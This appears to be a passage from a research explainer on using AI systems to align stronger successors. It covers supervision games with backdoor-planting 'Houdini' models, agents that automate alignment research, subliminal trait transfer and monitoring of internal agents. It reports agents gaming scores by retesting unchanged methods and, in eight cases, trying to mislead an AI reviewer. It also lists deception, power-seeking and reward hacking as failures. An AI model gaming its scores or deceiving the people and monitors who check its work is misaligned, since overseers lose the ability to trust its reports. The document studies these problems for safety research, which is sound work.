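|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1% |
| 400 points | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 9% |
| None | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | 50% |

Smaller steps help up to a point when the Guard has a large head start. A Guard sometimes loses even to a Houdini of equal ability, so each step carries some fixed risk, however small the step is. For a very large head start, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, or about seven here. With no head start, a single jump is the best option, but it will almost certainly fail.

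In the games where Guards gain more from ability, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for moderate gaps and one for large ones. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should design supervision in which the supervisor starts with an advantage and gains more from ability than its opponent does. This helps anyone planning a chain, because developers can measure both quantities rather than rely on the general hope that small steps are safer.

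However, the calculation leaves out a large part of the step, because it assumes that a Houdini becomes a trustworthy Guard for the next round once a Guard has beaten it. Catching a model that plants a backdoor doesn't remove its tendency to plant them. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, and the Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to play a part.

### Automated alignment researchers

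In 2026 Anthropic's researchers began to give alignment research to AIs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with their mistakes). The next month, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that a team of agents had outperformed people on Burns's problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor.

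According to Claw Times, the people spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap. The comparison is therefore between searching for new methods and tuning old ones.

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten failures:

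- Sycophancy
- Giving in to jailbreaks
- Obeying prompt injections
- Seeking power
- Deception
- Making claims that a source doesn't support
- Social bias
- Violating privacy
- Reward hacking
- Concealing uncertainty

The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers understand well.

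For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing how well it works.
2. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
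4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tries again.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. If a model starts at 0.6 out of 1 and reaches 0.9, the method scores 75%. The program combines the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets an overall score of zero. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

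The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. Optimising for several benchmarks seems to matter, because agents that optimised for only one found methods that didn't generalise.

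### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the people closed 20%.

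These people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents could try repeatedly. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

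The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. There were only about four human ideas for each failure, and the best of four equally good ideas would score about one standard deviation too high. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference on deception, but it makes the exact margin unreliable.

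The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that current agents can search for solutions on their own once someone has specified what counts as success.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents retested an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer about what their method did. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, so an agent more focused on its score could be harder to catch.

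### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

The induction needs AIs to align stronger AIs, but in most of the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models that were much less capable than itself. In one experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods.

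After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best version of Opus 4.8 had an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 training examples, whereas published methods for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

This is the most direct test so far of an AI aligning a stronger one, and the result is good. But the two models were very close in ability. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of AI ability, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The result also covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce, measured with the same kind of simulated conversation it was optimising for. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks, which a real successor would usually go through.

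### Known failures and hidden ones

An agent can fix a known failure by trial and error, without understanding why a method works, because it can measure the failure after each change. It can't do this if the failure has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may lack a benchmark because it appears only in the newest models, or because it was too minor to bother with in weaker ones. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what developers knew at generation N, and checking the predictions against past generations.

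Some failures are measurable but slow to appear. Five agents that each test one method every half hour could test at most 480 methods in 48 hours. If a failure showed up only after an AI had worked on a project for two days, the same agents could test only five in that time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capabilities because feedback on capabilities often comes sooner than feedback on failures like these.

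In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if no AI sabotages the research, it could look convincing and still contain a critical error that neither people nor AIs notice. This would be worse than finding no way to align the next generation, because developers would go ahead with false confidence instead of knowing they had failed. They think such an error is likely because alignment includes important tasks with no clear measure of success, many of which are hard for anyone to check.

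The August study avoids this problem by using failures that benchmarks can detect. It is therefore good evidence that AIs can do the measurable part of the step, but almost no evidence about whether they would find a flaw nobody had thought to measure. Even a good score on the deception benchmarks can't rule out deceptive alignment.

### Traits that pass between models unnoticed

One possible flaw of this kind comes from the supervisor itself. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

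1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. Its output never mentions cats.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on the numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. It sometimes says cats, and may even add a pun about them.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, versions of GPT-4.1 and a smaller open model, and other researchers later found it in another open model. Cloud's team also showed that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through numbers alone. The effect occurred mostly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

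This matters for recursive alignment because generation N may write much of the training data for generation N+1. If N has a hidden flaw, it could pass the flaw on unintentionally, and people who read the data would see nothing wrong. The risk should be larger when developers make the successor by further training the same base model than when they train it from scratch. Sonnet 5 built its examples from simple templates and public datasets, which probably gave it fewer ways to pass on a flaw than writing freely would have.

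The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid the problem by training all of the model's weights. But OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA also explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Until they can, it is safer not to rely on reading the training data to check what one generation of models passes to the next.

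### How much AI research do AIs already do?

The induction also needs a first generation that can do useful research. AI companies have published several measures of how close they are, and all the figures in this table are self-reported:

| Measure | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that AI leads | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Research and development in which AI at least collaborates | over 90% | Anthropic |
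| Measured areas in which AI is fully autonomous | none | Anthropic |
| Agent work for each day of human work | 3.1 days | OpenAI |

Anthropic's figures use a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AIs to judge AI work is risky.

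There is some reason to treat a company's figures about itself with caution. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. An index with nothing at AL5 is therefore not very reassuring.

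People directly check little of this work, according to Anthropic's figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined over a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. AIs therefore already do most of the supervision of AI research at Anthropic, though people still set the rules and handle the most serious cases.

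OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 days of agent work reported by Fortune (2026) show how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

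### Research without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more independent test. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on the personas of language models and the other on how to detect that a model's data have changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

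They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and stuck with less promising ones. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their money for model use unspent.

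Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or its software.

Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that beat the human ideas in Anthropic's August study. It did well when it could measure its progress and badly when it had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. Carlsmith expected research to be easiest to evaluate when a single number measures success, and these studies suggest that such research is also the easiest to automate. But he was counting on experimental research more broadly, including experiments with no obvious score, which these agents couldn't yet do well.

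Kirgis and colleagues had the agents get feedback on their drafts from an AI reviewer. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train AIs to do better research. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also never have recommended acceptance, and neither paper was good enough to test whether this one would accept good research.
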